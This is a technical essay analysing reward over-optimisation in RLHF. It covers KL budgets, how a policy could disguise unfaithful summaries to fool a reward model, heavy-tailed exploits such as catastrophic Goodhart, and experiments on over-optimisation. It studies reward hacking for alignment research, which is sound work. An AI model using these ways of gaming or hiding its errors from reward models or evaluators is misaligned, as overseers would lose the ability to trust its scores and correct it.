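RLHF also penalizes divergence, whereas the theorem caps it, and the difference can matter. In *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019) give an attacker a payoff equal to its chance of fooling the defender, minus a penalty for the distribution it adopts. When the defender decides after many samples and the non-attack distribution is far enough from the attacker's options, the error falls as fast as if the attacker could use only the distribution with the lowest penalty. This is because the chance of fooling the defender shrinks exponentially with the number of samples while the penalty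 does not, so a better disguise no longer justifies a larger penalty. In RLHF, the policy collects a reward for every response rather than for one verdict at the end of a long series, so the gain from a disguise can keep exceeding its KL penalty.

A total KL below the witness capacity therefore does not prove safety. To apply the theorem, a developer would have to measure the shift separately for good and bad responses.

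### Each score comes from one response

Yasodharan and Loiseau distinguish a defender who judges every sample from one who judges once, after seeing a whole sequence. The theorem concerns the second kind. Fathi's earlier paper, *The Informational Basis of Social Choice under Model Uncertainty*, states that its error bound of exp(−nC) requires the pieces of evidence to be independent and identically distributed given the correct frame.

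A reward model scores each response separately, and scoring the same response again returns the same number. The policy's next response may differ in quality, so its score is not further evidence about the first. The partial manipulation described earlier, which leaves 60% of faithful and 40% of unfaithful summaries unhedged, therefore doubles the error of a judgement based on one summary to 40%. Below the boundary, the theorem guarantees vanishing error only as the number of samples grows, which never happens here.

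Training does pool many responses in another way. Each update pushes the policy towards kinds of response that score well on average, so random errors in individual scores largely cancel, but bias remains. In the example with one point for an unhedged summary, the manipulation cuts the average lead of faithful summaries from 0.6 points to 0.2. Training still favours them, but a third as strongly. If unfaithful summaries were ahead, more data would push the policy towards them more reliably.

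The assumption fits an auditor much better than a reward model. An auditor checking whether one version of a policy writes faithful summaries can collect thousands of its summaries under the same conditions. The policy changes during training, but the result by Brandão and colleagues allows for an actor who reacts to earlier samples, provided the actor stays within its budget at each step.

### A policy can look better by being better

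Changing the evidence is manipulation only if the truth stays the same. *Strategic classification*, the study of people who adapt to a classifier's decisions, began by assuming that it does. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a school that notices children from homes with many books do well. If the school uses the number of books to choose pupils, parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. In the paper's game, a Jury publishes a classifier and a Contestant may then alter their features at a cost. The Jury succeeds when its decision matches the truth about the Contestant's original features, so no alteration can make the Contestant more deserving.

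*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) drops this restriction. Its example is a company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source software. Applicants who contribute more to get the job become better engineers if contributing builds skill, but not if contributing is only a result of skill. The paper defines the improvement that a classifier causes as the average true quality after people have responded to it, minus the average before. The classifier encourages improvement if this difference is positive, and gaming otherwise. Which case applies can't be determined from any amount of data on how features and quality are associated, because it depends on what causes what. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a classifier that reliably encourages improvement is at least as hard as discovering those causes.

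A classifier can encourage improvement even if it reads only a symptom of quality. This happens in one of their examples when changing the symptom together with a cause of quality takes less effort than changing the symptom alone. The KL penalty can create a similar situation, because the reference policy determines which changes incur a small penalty. Suppose the reward model reads only tone, and training raises the share of unhedged summaries from 50% to 90% without changing the proportion of faithful summaries among either the hedged or the unhedged ones. Choosing responses purely by score, as best-of-n does, has this effect. Since 80% of unhedged summaries are faithful, the faithful share of all summaries rises from 50% to 74%.

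The signal nevertheless weakens. Now 97% of faithful summaries and 69% of unfaithful ones are unhedged, so the score picks the faithful summary from a mixed pair 64% of the time instead of 80%. The shift is 0.368 nats, well above the witness capacity of 0.223. A reader could conclude from those two numbers alone that the policy had erased the signal, when the policy had mostly improved.

The KL penalty doesn't distinguish between the two. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam, where some changes defeat the spammer's purpose. For example, removing a link to malware makes the message harmless. The KL penalty isn't tied to purpose or truth in this way. It discourages text that the reference policy would seldom write, so it penalizes an improbable true sentence as much as an equally improbable false one. A penalty that tracked quality would help, but according to Miller and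 colleagues, constructing one also requires knowing what causes quality.

So the truth is not fixed in RLHF, and a large KL divergence does not by itself indicate manipulation.

### What the policy has to know

Hardt and colleagues' Contestant knows the classifier, the cost of each change and the true rule. This assumption is still standard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) uses a definition in which the Contestant always makes the best response to the published classifier. A policy in RLHF starts with much less information, because it has no access to the reward model's weights and has to learn from the scores what raises them.

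Keeping the reward model secret is a weaker protection than it seems. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is not robust, since outsiders can often learn a classifier from its decisions, and RLHF gives the policy a score for each response it writes in training. Complete imitation doesn't require knowing the test. If good and bad responses have the same distribution of the evidence being tested, no test of that evidence can tell them apart. Tondi and colleagues found a single attack that, for long sequences, is the best available against any defender who judges by how often each symbol occurs. The attack does not depend on the two original distributions.

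The policy's inability to identify its own mistakes is a bigger obstacle. Tondi and colleagues separate attackers who know which explanation is true from attackers who do not and so have to treat both cases alike. A summariser may be unable to distinguish its unfaithful summaries from its faithful ones. If it deletes a fixed fraction of all hedges, regardless of faithfulness, the gap between the piles starts at 60 percentage points and stays proportional to the share of hedges that remain, so it closes only when every hedge has gone. For the unfaithful pile this requires 1.609 nats, against 0.832 for imitation aimed at the unfaithful summaries alone. A policy that cannot identify its mistakes can therefore still hide them, but it needs about twice as many nats.

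RLHF therefore meets the assumption of full knowledge only in part, though more closely as training goes on. The degree of knowledge affects how quickly and easily a policy can erase the signal, but not what happens once the signal is gone.

### The direction that survives

If good and bad responses produce the same distribution of evidence, no test of that evidence can separate them. This half of the limit holds for any reward model or other test, however good, and for any number of responses.

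Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, proves a counterpart for tests of whole models. If two hypotheses about a model's goals or constraints predict the same behaviour in every situation an evaluation can cover, its results cannot favour either one, even if the model would behave differently elsewhere. A commenter makes a similar point about rewards in an online discussion of *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a paper on RLHF with evaluators who see only part of what happens. The commenter observes that if two states differ in value but look the same, no reward based on appearance can make an agent prefer the better one. Better evidence could still distinguish them, so the result only rules out learning more from the same scores.

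The limit's guarantee that a KL divergence below the witness capacity leaves a usable signal does not hold in RLHF. The reward model may ignore the cues that remain, and the total divergence can be small even when a few bad responses have shifted a lot. A divergence above the capacity does not show that the signal is gone either, because a policy can diverge just as far by producing better work.

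A narrower guarantee holds if the share of good responses stays at w. A policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy is below −ln Σ p^w q^(1−w) cannot have made the scores of good and bad responses identical. Here p and q are the score distributions of good and bad responses under the reference policy. Estimating the threshold therefore requires judging the quality of a sample of the reference policy's responses without using the reward model. The guarantee rules out only complete removal of the signal. A policy below the threshold may already have removed most of it, or made the reward model score its worse responses higher.

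## How large a manipulation budget the KL penalty leaves the policy

RLHF has no built-in equivalent of Fathi's obfuscation capacity, but developers usually measure the policy's KL divergence from its reference policy, which could serve as a stand-in. This divergence is an upper bound, in nats, on how far the distribution of scores has shifted, though the actual shift may be far smaller.

### From responses to scores

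The bound comes from the data-processing inequality. Passing two distributions through the same function never increases the KL divergence between them. A reward model is such a function, since it turns each response to a prompt into a number. For any prompt, therefore,

KL(policy's scores ‖ reference policy's scores) ≤ KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

By the chain rule, the difference between the two sides is the average divergence among responses that share a score. For example, if the reward model ignores spelling, a summariser that switched from British to American spelling could diverge from its reference policy by several nats on a long summary without changing its scores.

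### The optimal policy

How much of the KL goes into the scores depends on what training does, and for the RLHF objective the best possible policy has an exact formula. Write r(y) for the score of response y. The optimum is

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, take the logarithm of the formula and substitute it into the objective. For any policy π,

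average score − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π\*. In the running example, an unhedged summary scores one point more than a hedged one. If β is 0.455, exp(1/β) is 9, so the odds of an unhedged summary rise from 1:1 to 9:1. This is the earlier shift from 50% to 90%, which has a KL divergence of 0.368 nats.

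For any one prompt, the ratio of π\* to the reference policy depends only on the response's score. Responses with equal scores therefore keep their relative probabilities, so the extra term in the chain rule is zero and the data-processing inequality becomes an equality. This means the KL between the two policies' score distributions equals the full KL between the policies. Pooling scores from many prompts can hide part of this KL, because Z differs from prompt to prompt.

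The formula also limits how the optimum can obscure quality, because the proportion of good responses at each score stays the same as under the reference policy. If good and bad responses have normally distributed scores with equal variance, the optimum raises both averages by the same amount, and the score separates them as well as before, whatever the value of β. The signal disappears when scores have a maximum and all responses reach it. In the summary example, as β approaches zero, every summary becomes unhedged and gets the same score, at a KL divergence of only 0.693 nats.

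In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the formula's predictions on robots. The formula predicts that, under weak optimisation, an outcome will become more common if it scores above the average of the outcomes it can replace. Their robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and a reward model called Robometer scored images of each attempt. A random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time, but outscored a failure in which the robot opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time. Most other failures scored very low, so the formula predicts that both successes and wrong-drawer failures will replace them. After training, successes had risen by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the researchers trained on the simulator's own record of task completion instead, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, within the margin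 of error. For a second task, stacking cubes, they predicted before training which of three layouts would go wrong. The share of wrong cubes stacked rose from 20% to 69% in that layout and did not rise in the other two.

Language models trained by reinforcement learning fall well short of the optimum. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived the largest possible gain in average score:

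gain = β × [KL(π\* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π\*)].

In the summary example, 0.455 × (0.368 + 0.511) is 0.4, which matches the rise in the average score. They also showed how to estimate the gain and the KL before any training, using only the reference policy's responses, usually with fewer than a thousand samples per prompt. They compared this limit with real methods on two tasks: summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and making a 7-billion-parameter model's answers safer. Best-of-n came close to the limit at every KL. PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, raised the score much less for the same KL, as did DPO, which trains directly on human comparisons without a reward model.

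A trained policy has therefore raised its scores less efficiently than its KL suggests. This inefficiency doesn't protect against obfuscation, because a policy that departs from the formula can also change the mix of good and bad responses at a given score, as one-sided imitation does.

### The ceiling on score gains

The identity for the optimum also shows how far any policy can raise its average score with a given KL. Suppose the reference policy's scores are *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In symbols, the logarithm of the average of exp(t(r − mean)) is at most t²σ²/2 for every t. Setting t = 1/β in the identity gives

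gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every positive t, and the tightest choice, t = √(2·KL)/σ, gives

gain ≤ σ√(2·KL).

A policy that has moved 2 nats of KL from the reference policy can raise its average score by at most 2σ, and one that has moved 8 nats by at most 4σ. Doubling the maximum gain takes four times the KL. Mroueh (2024) points out in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that a better training algorithm can't exceed this limit. Only heavier tails in the reference policy's scores can raise it. For tails slightly heavier than a normal distribution's, Mroueh's bound has an additional term proportional to the KL.

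When scores are normally distributed, the optimum reaches the ceiling exactly, so a few nats are a large budget. If bad responses score two standard deviations below good ones, a shift of 2 nats among the bad ones is enough to make the scores match.

Best-of-n also has a limited KL, usually given as ln n − (n − 1)/n. This formula comes from ranking each response by the share of the reference policy's responses that score below it. These ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the highest of n ranks has density nu^(n−1) at u. The KL is the average of ln(nu^(n−1)) under this density, which equals ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u), and the average of ln u is −1/n.

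The derivation assumes that the n draws never tie, which also rules out drawing the same response twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general the formula is an upper bound on the true KL. In their simplest example, which has two equally likely answers with different scores, the true KL never exceeds 0.693 nats, but the formula gives 5.91 at n = 1,000. They also proved that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For sixteen draws and a δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats, so the formula is inaccurate mainly for very short answers.

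The table compares the ceiling with the gain that best-of-n achieves when scores are normal.

| Draws (n) | KL bound, nats | Ceiling on the gain | Average gain, normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62σ | 0.56σ |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92σ | 1.77σ |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69σ | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44σ | 3.24σ |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 4.05σ | 3.85σ |

Best-of-n also cannot make any response more than n times as likely as it was before selection, while reinforcement learning has no comparable limit on individual responses.

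### Heavy-tailed errors

The square-root ceiling depends on the tails of the score distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the tails are heavy, a policy can gain an enormous average score with very little KL divergence from the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed in their sense if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

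Their construction takes all the responses that score above some threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t, for a constant c. Since each of them scores at least t, the average rises by about c or more. The KL is roughly

(c/t) × ln[(c/t) / P(score > t)].

With heavy tails, the logarithm grows more slowly than the threshold t, so the product shrinks towards zero as t rises, while the gain does not shrink. The construction reweights responses by score alone, so differences in wording among responses with the same score add no further KL.

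For example, suppose the chance that a response from the reference policy scores above t is 1/t³, for t of at least 1. One response in a billion then scores above 1,000. A policy that writes such responses 1% of the time raises its average score by about 15 points and diverges from the reference policy by 0.15 nats. If it instead writes responses that score above 100,000 once in ten thousand times, the average rises by the same 15 points, but the divergence is only 0.0024 nats. If scores were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, raising the average by 15 points would require a divergence of 150 nats.

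Whether the higher score reflects better responses depends on what causes the extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues model the score as true quality plus error. If quality has light tails and error has heavy ones, almost all extreme scores come from error. The policy's average quality then stays about the same, because it writes nearly everything as before and adds only a few responses whose scores are far too high. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

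Light tails are safer if the error is independent of quality. The factor exp((quality + error)/β) in the optimal policy then splits into one factor for quality and one for error, so optimisation raises quality as if the error were absent. Without independence, this can fail even when the error averages zero at every level of quality. In one example, quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses within one point of average quality and is zero for all others. To score 6 through quality alone, a response must be six standard deviations above average. A middling response can reach the same score with an error of about three standard deviations, which is far more likely. Selecting for higher and higher scores therefore yields overrated middling responses, and quality never rises by more than about one point.

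Kwa and colleagues then checked the tails of the score distributions for two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, which are closer to what a policy would write. Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier.

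Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best one was so improbable under the Llama model that a policy writing it 1% of the time would diverge from that model by 13.35 nats, yet raise its average score by only 0.026. With the same KL divergence, a policy could write only responses that score in the top 1 in 630,000 of its ordinary ones. This exploit is therefore a very poor use of the budget. There was no sign of catastrophic Goodhart in these models, but the tests can't rule it out, because the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Light-tailed scores also don't guarantee that errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent.

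A policy trained to find exploits may find heavy tails in the reward distribution that samples of ordinary text do not reveal. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied such an attack in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model received the policy's token IDs directly and never saw the prompt, so nonsense could score very highly. With a KL penalty, the distribution of scores developed a heavy upper tail, and the attacked model's scores kept rising after a separate reward model's scores had begun to fall.

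They proposed replacing KL with a *Rényi divergence*, which gives more weight to responses whose probability has risen a lot. KL is the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of π/π_ref. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average of π/π_ref, so a single huge ratio can dominate it. In the example with 1/t³ tails, the two policies have KL divergences of 0.15 and 0.0024 nats, but their order-2 divergences are 11.5 and 16.1, so the more extreme exploit now has the larger penalty. Zhang and colleagues proved that a cap on Rényi divergence limits the gain in score for a broad class of heavy tails.

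In a controlled experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy was trained on scores raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, with the original sign kept. This leaves the ranking of responses unchanged but makes the tails of the score distribution much heavier. The gold reward rose and then collapsed with the KL penalty, whereas it rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. Both sets of results involve rewards made unusually easy to exploit, so they show that the choice of divergence can matter, but not that ordinary reward models need a different one.

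Clipping scores to a fixed range would also remove heavy tails, but then the reward model could not register real differences beyond the range.

### A price on divergence

The coefficient β doesn't fix how far the policy moves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, describes β as a price on movement away from the reference policy, and how much movement results depends on what the policy can gain. For normal scores with standard deviation σ, the optimum's divergence is

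KL = σ²/(2β²).

With σ = 1, a β of 0.5 gives a KL of 2 nats, 0.25 gives 8 nats, and 0.1 gives 50. Doubling every score at the same β quadruples the KL. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that for any cap on KL, some value of β produces the same optimal policy. Finding that value requires knowing how the scores are distributed. Some implementations instead adjust β during training to hold the KL near a target, which makes the penalty behave more like a cap.

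A small KL coefficient β also magnifies the reward model's mistakes. In the optimal policy, overrating a response by e points multiplies its probability relative to an equally good, correctly scored response by exp(e/β). At β = 0.25, overrating by two points gives a factor of about 3,000. Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed that this exponential factor determines how much gold reward a policy loses by training on the proxy.

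If the score has a maximum, the optimal policy can diverge only so far from the reference policy, even when β is tiny. If a share s of the reference policy's responses earn one point and the rest earn nothing, the optimal policy's KL divergence never exceeds −ln s, because the policy has nothing more to gain once all its responses earn the point. For s = 10%, this limit is 2.3 nats.

### Averages over prompts and tokens

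Theoretical work differs on whether to limit the average KL over prompts or the KL on each one. Mroueh limits the average, whereas Zhang and colleagues set a separate budget for each prompt. Beirami and colleagues analyse one prompt at a time but note that in practice training optimises an average.

KL can be spread unevenly across prompts even when the policy isn't trying to conceal anything, because the optimal policy moves furthest on prompts where scores vary most. Suppose β = 1 and scores are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on nine prompts in ten and 3 on the tenth. The high-variance prompts might be medical questions on which a confident tone makes a large difference to the score. By the formula above, the KL is 0.125 nats on the ordinary prompts and 4.5 on the medical ones, for an average of 0.56 nats. Applying the square-root ceiling to that average suggests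 that scores have risen by at most about one standard deviation, but on the medical questions they have risen by three.

A tenth of the prompts account for 80% of the divergence, which a developer who saw only the average would miss. The best-of-n bound avoids this problem because it holds for every prompt.

Averaging the KL over tokens can also mislead. The KL of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at its tokens, so 0.01 nats per token looks negligible but comes to 4 nats over 400 tokens. Algorithms also differ in how they apply the penalty. PPO, as used in early RLHF, subtracts it from the reward, while GRPO adds a separate penalty at each token to the training loss. According to *ARMOR* (2026), work on reasoning tasks often adds the penalty to the loss to avoid penalising long responses. But an early token can lead the policy into text that the reference policy would hardly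 ever write. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that the correct update for each token has to include the divergence at later tokens, which GRPO's original penalty leaves out. The β in a GRPO configuration is therefore not the β in the formula for the optimum, and the whole-response KL has to be measured directly to know how far the policy has moved.

### The same distance in different directions

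Even an accurate KL for every prompt would not show whether the policy had moved towards the reward model's errors. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a simple bound for errors that lie within a range of width M. Relative to the reference policy, the average error can grow by at most

M√(KL/2).

The bound is a tenth of the range at 0.02 nats, which is informative, but it reaches the entire range at 2 nats and is uninformative from there on.

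Wahi also shows that a policy close to the reference policy can have a larger average reward error than one farther away. For example, a reference policy might write three worthless responses with equal probability, while the reward model wrongly gives the second one a point. A policy that writes the first response 70% of the time and splits the rest evenly has a KL divergence of 0.28 nats from the reference and lowers the average error from 0.33 to 0.15. A policy that writes the second response 40% of the time, by writing the third less often, has a divergence of only 0.013 nats but raises the average error to 0.40.

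The robot experiments had the same problem. Policies that learned to open the wrong drawer had about the same KL divergence from the initial policy as policies trained on rewards that did not encourage this. Luo and colleagues could tell them apart only by checking which drawer had opened.

### Training with a weak penalty or none

Some recent methods don't use a KL penalty. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO that developers use mainly for reasoning, removes it, as *ARMOR* and *BFS-PO* (2026) both describe. DAPO keeps *clipping*, which discourages any single update from changing a token's probability by more than a set proportion. But because clipping compares the policy only with a recent version of itself, small changes can add up. If each update raised an initially rare token's probability by 20%, fifty updates would raise it about 9,100-fold.

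Programs can often check answers to reasoning tasks. A reward for correct answers has a maximum and few errors to exploit, so removing the KL penalty is less risky than with a learned reward model. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), however, GRPO without a KL term still collapsed on tasks that gave a reward only at the end, and its error rate grew as training continued. The penalty in that experiment tied the policy to a recent snapshot of itself, so it stabilised the updates but didn't limit how far the policy could move from its starting point.

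Moving the reference policy during training weakens the limit in a similar way. Suppose a developer trains to the optimum, makes the result the new reference policy, and repeats. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), so k rounds produce the same policy as a single round with β/k. If scores are normally distributed, ten rounds of 0.5 nats each leave the policy 50 nats from the original reference policy.

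*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that such resets led to policies on whose outputs the reward model was more accurate, though one might expect them to make exploitation worse. Its explanation is that resets lead training to flatter regions, where small changes to the policy's parameters make little difference to the reward. The paper also tested a direct penalty on the size of the gradient, which favours flat regions without tying the policy to a reference. Policies trained with this penalty won more comparisons judged by a GPT model than policies trained with a KL penalty. If the explanation is right, the reward model's accuracy depends more on which region the policy reaches than on how many nats away it is.

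## What experiments on reward over-optimisation measured

Experiments on over-optimisation track a second measure of quality while the policy is optimised against the proxy, because KL divergence does not show whether the policy has improved or has only learned to score well. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI set the pattern in 2022 with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Researchers had often seen quality fall as the proxy reward rose, but human judgements were too expensive for them to measure the effect carefully.

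### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. It scored 100,000 pairs of responses, each pair to the same prompt, and the researchers labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred. They set aside a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

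In one example from the paper, the prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter proxy reward model selects the answer it scores highest from increasingly large sets of samples.

| Draws | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
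| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy reward model gives its highest score to the correct answer when there are ten samples, but to "tornado" when there are a hundred. The gold reward model also makes mistakes, scoring "pothole" above the correct answer, "sponge".

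### Two curves and their peaks

Single prompts are erratic, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve. As optimisation continues, the gold reward rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues plotted it against d = √KL, because for small changes KL grows with the square of the distance moved. Measured from the initial policy's average, the gold reward fitted

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d),

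where α and β are positive constants that differ between the two methods. A larger β makes the gold reward turn down sooner.

The peak is where the slope reaches zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at d = α/(2β), and the gold reward there is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is its position.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln d − β, which puts the peak at

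d = exp(α/β − 1),

with a gold reward of β times that d.

The paper shows its coefficients only on graphs, so the following values are illustrative. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 draws. The gold reward at that point is 0.63, in units of the gold score's standard deviation. Under the formula, the gold reward returns to its starting level at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion draws, so in practice best-of-n could never undo all of its gains. For reinforcement learning, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 give a peak of 0.90 at 20 nats and a return to the starting level at 148 nats. Reinforcement learning has no similar practical barrier, because it doesn't rely on drawing a rare response by chance.

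Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 draws (about 10 nats). Their formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. It has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small changes, and they chose it after other forms fitted worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

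### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

Larger reward models were harder to over-optimise. With the policy and the amount of data fixed, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size of proxy, and β fell as the proxy grew. The peak's position depends exponentially on 1/β, so a modest fall in β moves it a long way. In the illustrative example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises the gold reward there from 0.90 to 1.55.

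More data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, which corresponds to a test loss of 0.693. Repeating the same comparisons made almost no difference. Models that saw 2,000 comparisons once averaged a loss of 0.686, and those that saw the same 2,000 four times averaged 0.684. Seeing 8,000 different comparisons once lowered the loss to 0.655.

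Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in 2026. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different responses. If the quality of one response reveals nothing about the quality of another, the data can at best help a policy find the best of those 2M. For normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, this gives

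gain in gold reward ≤ σ√(2 min(KL, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all responses that would be suitable answers to a given prompt. The KL term is the square-root ceiling from the previous section. The new term means that, beyond a certain KL, further movement cannot buy more quality because the data have nothing more to teach. If p is 1, that point is 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the maximum gain by only 37%.

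Real reward models do generalise from one response to another, so the rule needed testing. Aouad and colleagues used their 70-billion-parameter gold model as the judge and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and recorded the peak gold reward on each curve. For the smallest proxy, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, so there is little reason to prefer the proposed rule to one with slightly faster growth. The trend also held when noise made a third of the labels differ from the gold model's ranking.

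The size of the policy mattered less. Gao and colleagues compared their usual policy with one of 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a better position and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. If larger policies were better at making bad answers look good, the gap might have been wider. However, two sizes of a GPT-3 model are not much evidence. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for systems capable of actively manipulating the reward model, which they judged their own models too weak to do.

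### Why reinforcement learning used more KL

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach the same gold reward and to over-optimise by the same amount. Best-of-n only picks among responses sampled from the initial policy, so its KL grows roughly with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of this KL may come from changes unrelated to the reward, such as a drift in wording that leaves the proxy and gold scores unchanged.

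Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL. Reinforcement learning at first gained less gold reward than best-of-n for the same proxy reward, but it went on to reach a higher peak. A gold reward peak at 6 nats for best-of-n therefore does not establish a safe KL limit for a policy trained with PPO.

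The KL penalty had little effect beyond that of stopping training sooner. Gao and colleagues trained policies with penalties of different strengths and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. At a given KL, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy rewards but no measurable gain in gold reward. PPO also has a built-in constraint that keeps each update close to a recent version of the policy. This constraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, and the researchers did not know why. They cautioned that the findings on the penalty might be particularly sensitive to training settings.

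### What a gap between proxy and gold reward shows

When the average proxy reward rises faster than the average gold reward, the policy is exploiting the proxy by getting higher scores than its responses merit. These two averages don't show whether the proxy score still separates good responses from bad ones.

Noise alone can produce a gap between proxy and gold scores. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are both normal with a variance of 1. If the optimal policy for the RLHF objective raises the average proxy score by four points, two points are real improvement and two are noise, which leaves a two-point gap. The correlation between proxy and gold scores is still 0.71, as it was before training, because the optimal policy shifts the averages without changing the spread. Wahi gives a simpler case in which the proxy adds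 the same constant to every gold score, so the gap is permanent even though the ranking is perfect.

Noise of this kind can't explain why the gold reward eventually falls, since half of every extra point of reward-model score would still be real improvement. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in those data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

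In the summariser example, the gap between proxy and gold scores is larger for the policy that leaves the proxy's signal intact. Suppose the gold score is one for a faithful summary and zero for an unfaithful one, and that proxy and gold both average 0.50 before training. Adding the stock opening to every summary opens a gap of 0.50, but the proxy still scores the faithful summary higher in 80% of mixed pairs. Removing hedges from unfaithful summaries until they sound as confident as the faithful ones opens a gap of only 0.30, but the proxy then does no better than chance at identifying the faithful summary.

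A policy can also destroy the signal without opening a gap between the proxy and gold scores, if the gold model has the same weakness as the proxy. If the gold model also gave higher scores to unhedged summaries, for example, its score would rise as the policy dropped hedges. This is a concern in Gao and colleagues' design because the proxies were trained on the gold model's labels and all of the models belonged to the GPT-3 family. The paper lists correlation between reward models as a reason its results might not carry over to human judges. It also does not cover errors in the gold standard itself, such as those that arise when labellers choose a response that only appears to do what they want.

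The falling part of the curve is easier to interpret for best-of-n, where it must come from mistakes the reward model already made before optimisation began. Best-of-n selects by score alone, so among responses to a prompt that share a score, the proportion of good ones stays as it was under the reference policy. The gold reward can therefore fall only if the reference policy's highest-scoring responses were already worse than some of those with lower scores. The same applies to the experiments by Aouad and colleagues, who selected or reweighted existing responses and trained no policy. Selection can make a score less informative by leaving only responses that score almost the same. It cannot reword a bad answer to resemble a good one, so these experiments could not have detected a policy doing that.

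Reinforcement learning can reword answers. In Gao and colleagues' runs, it reached different gold rewards from best-of-n at the same average proxy reward, so the relation between the two rewards depended on the optimisation method. The averages don't show whether bad responses became better disguised or the mix of responses changed in some other way.

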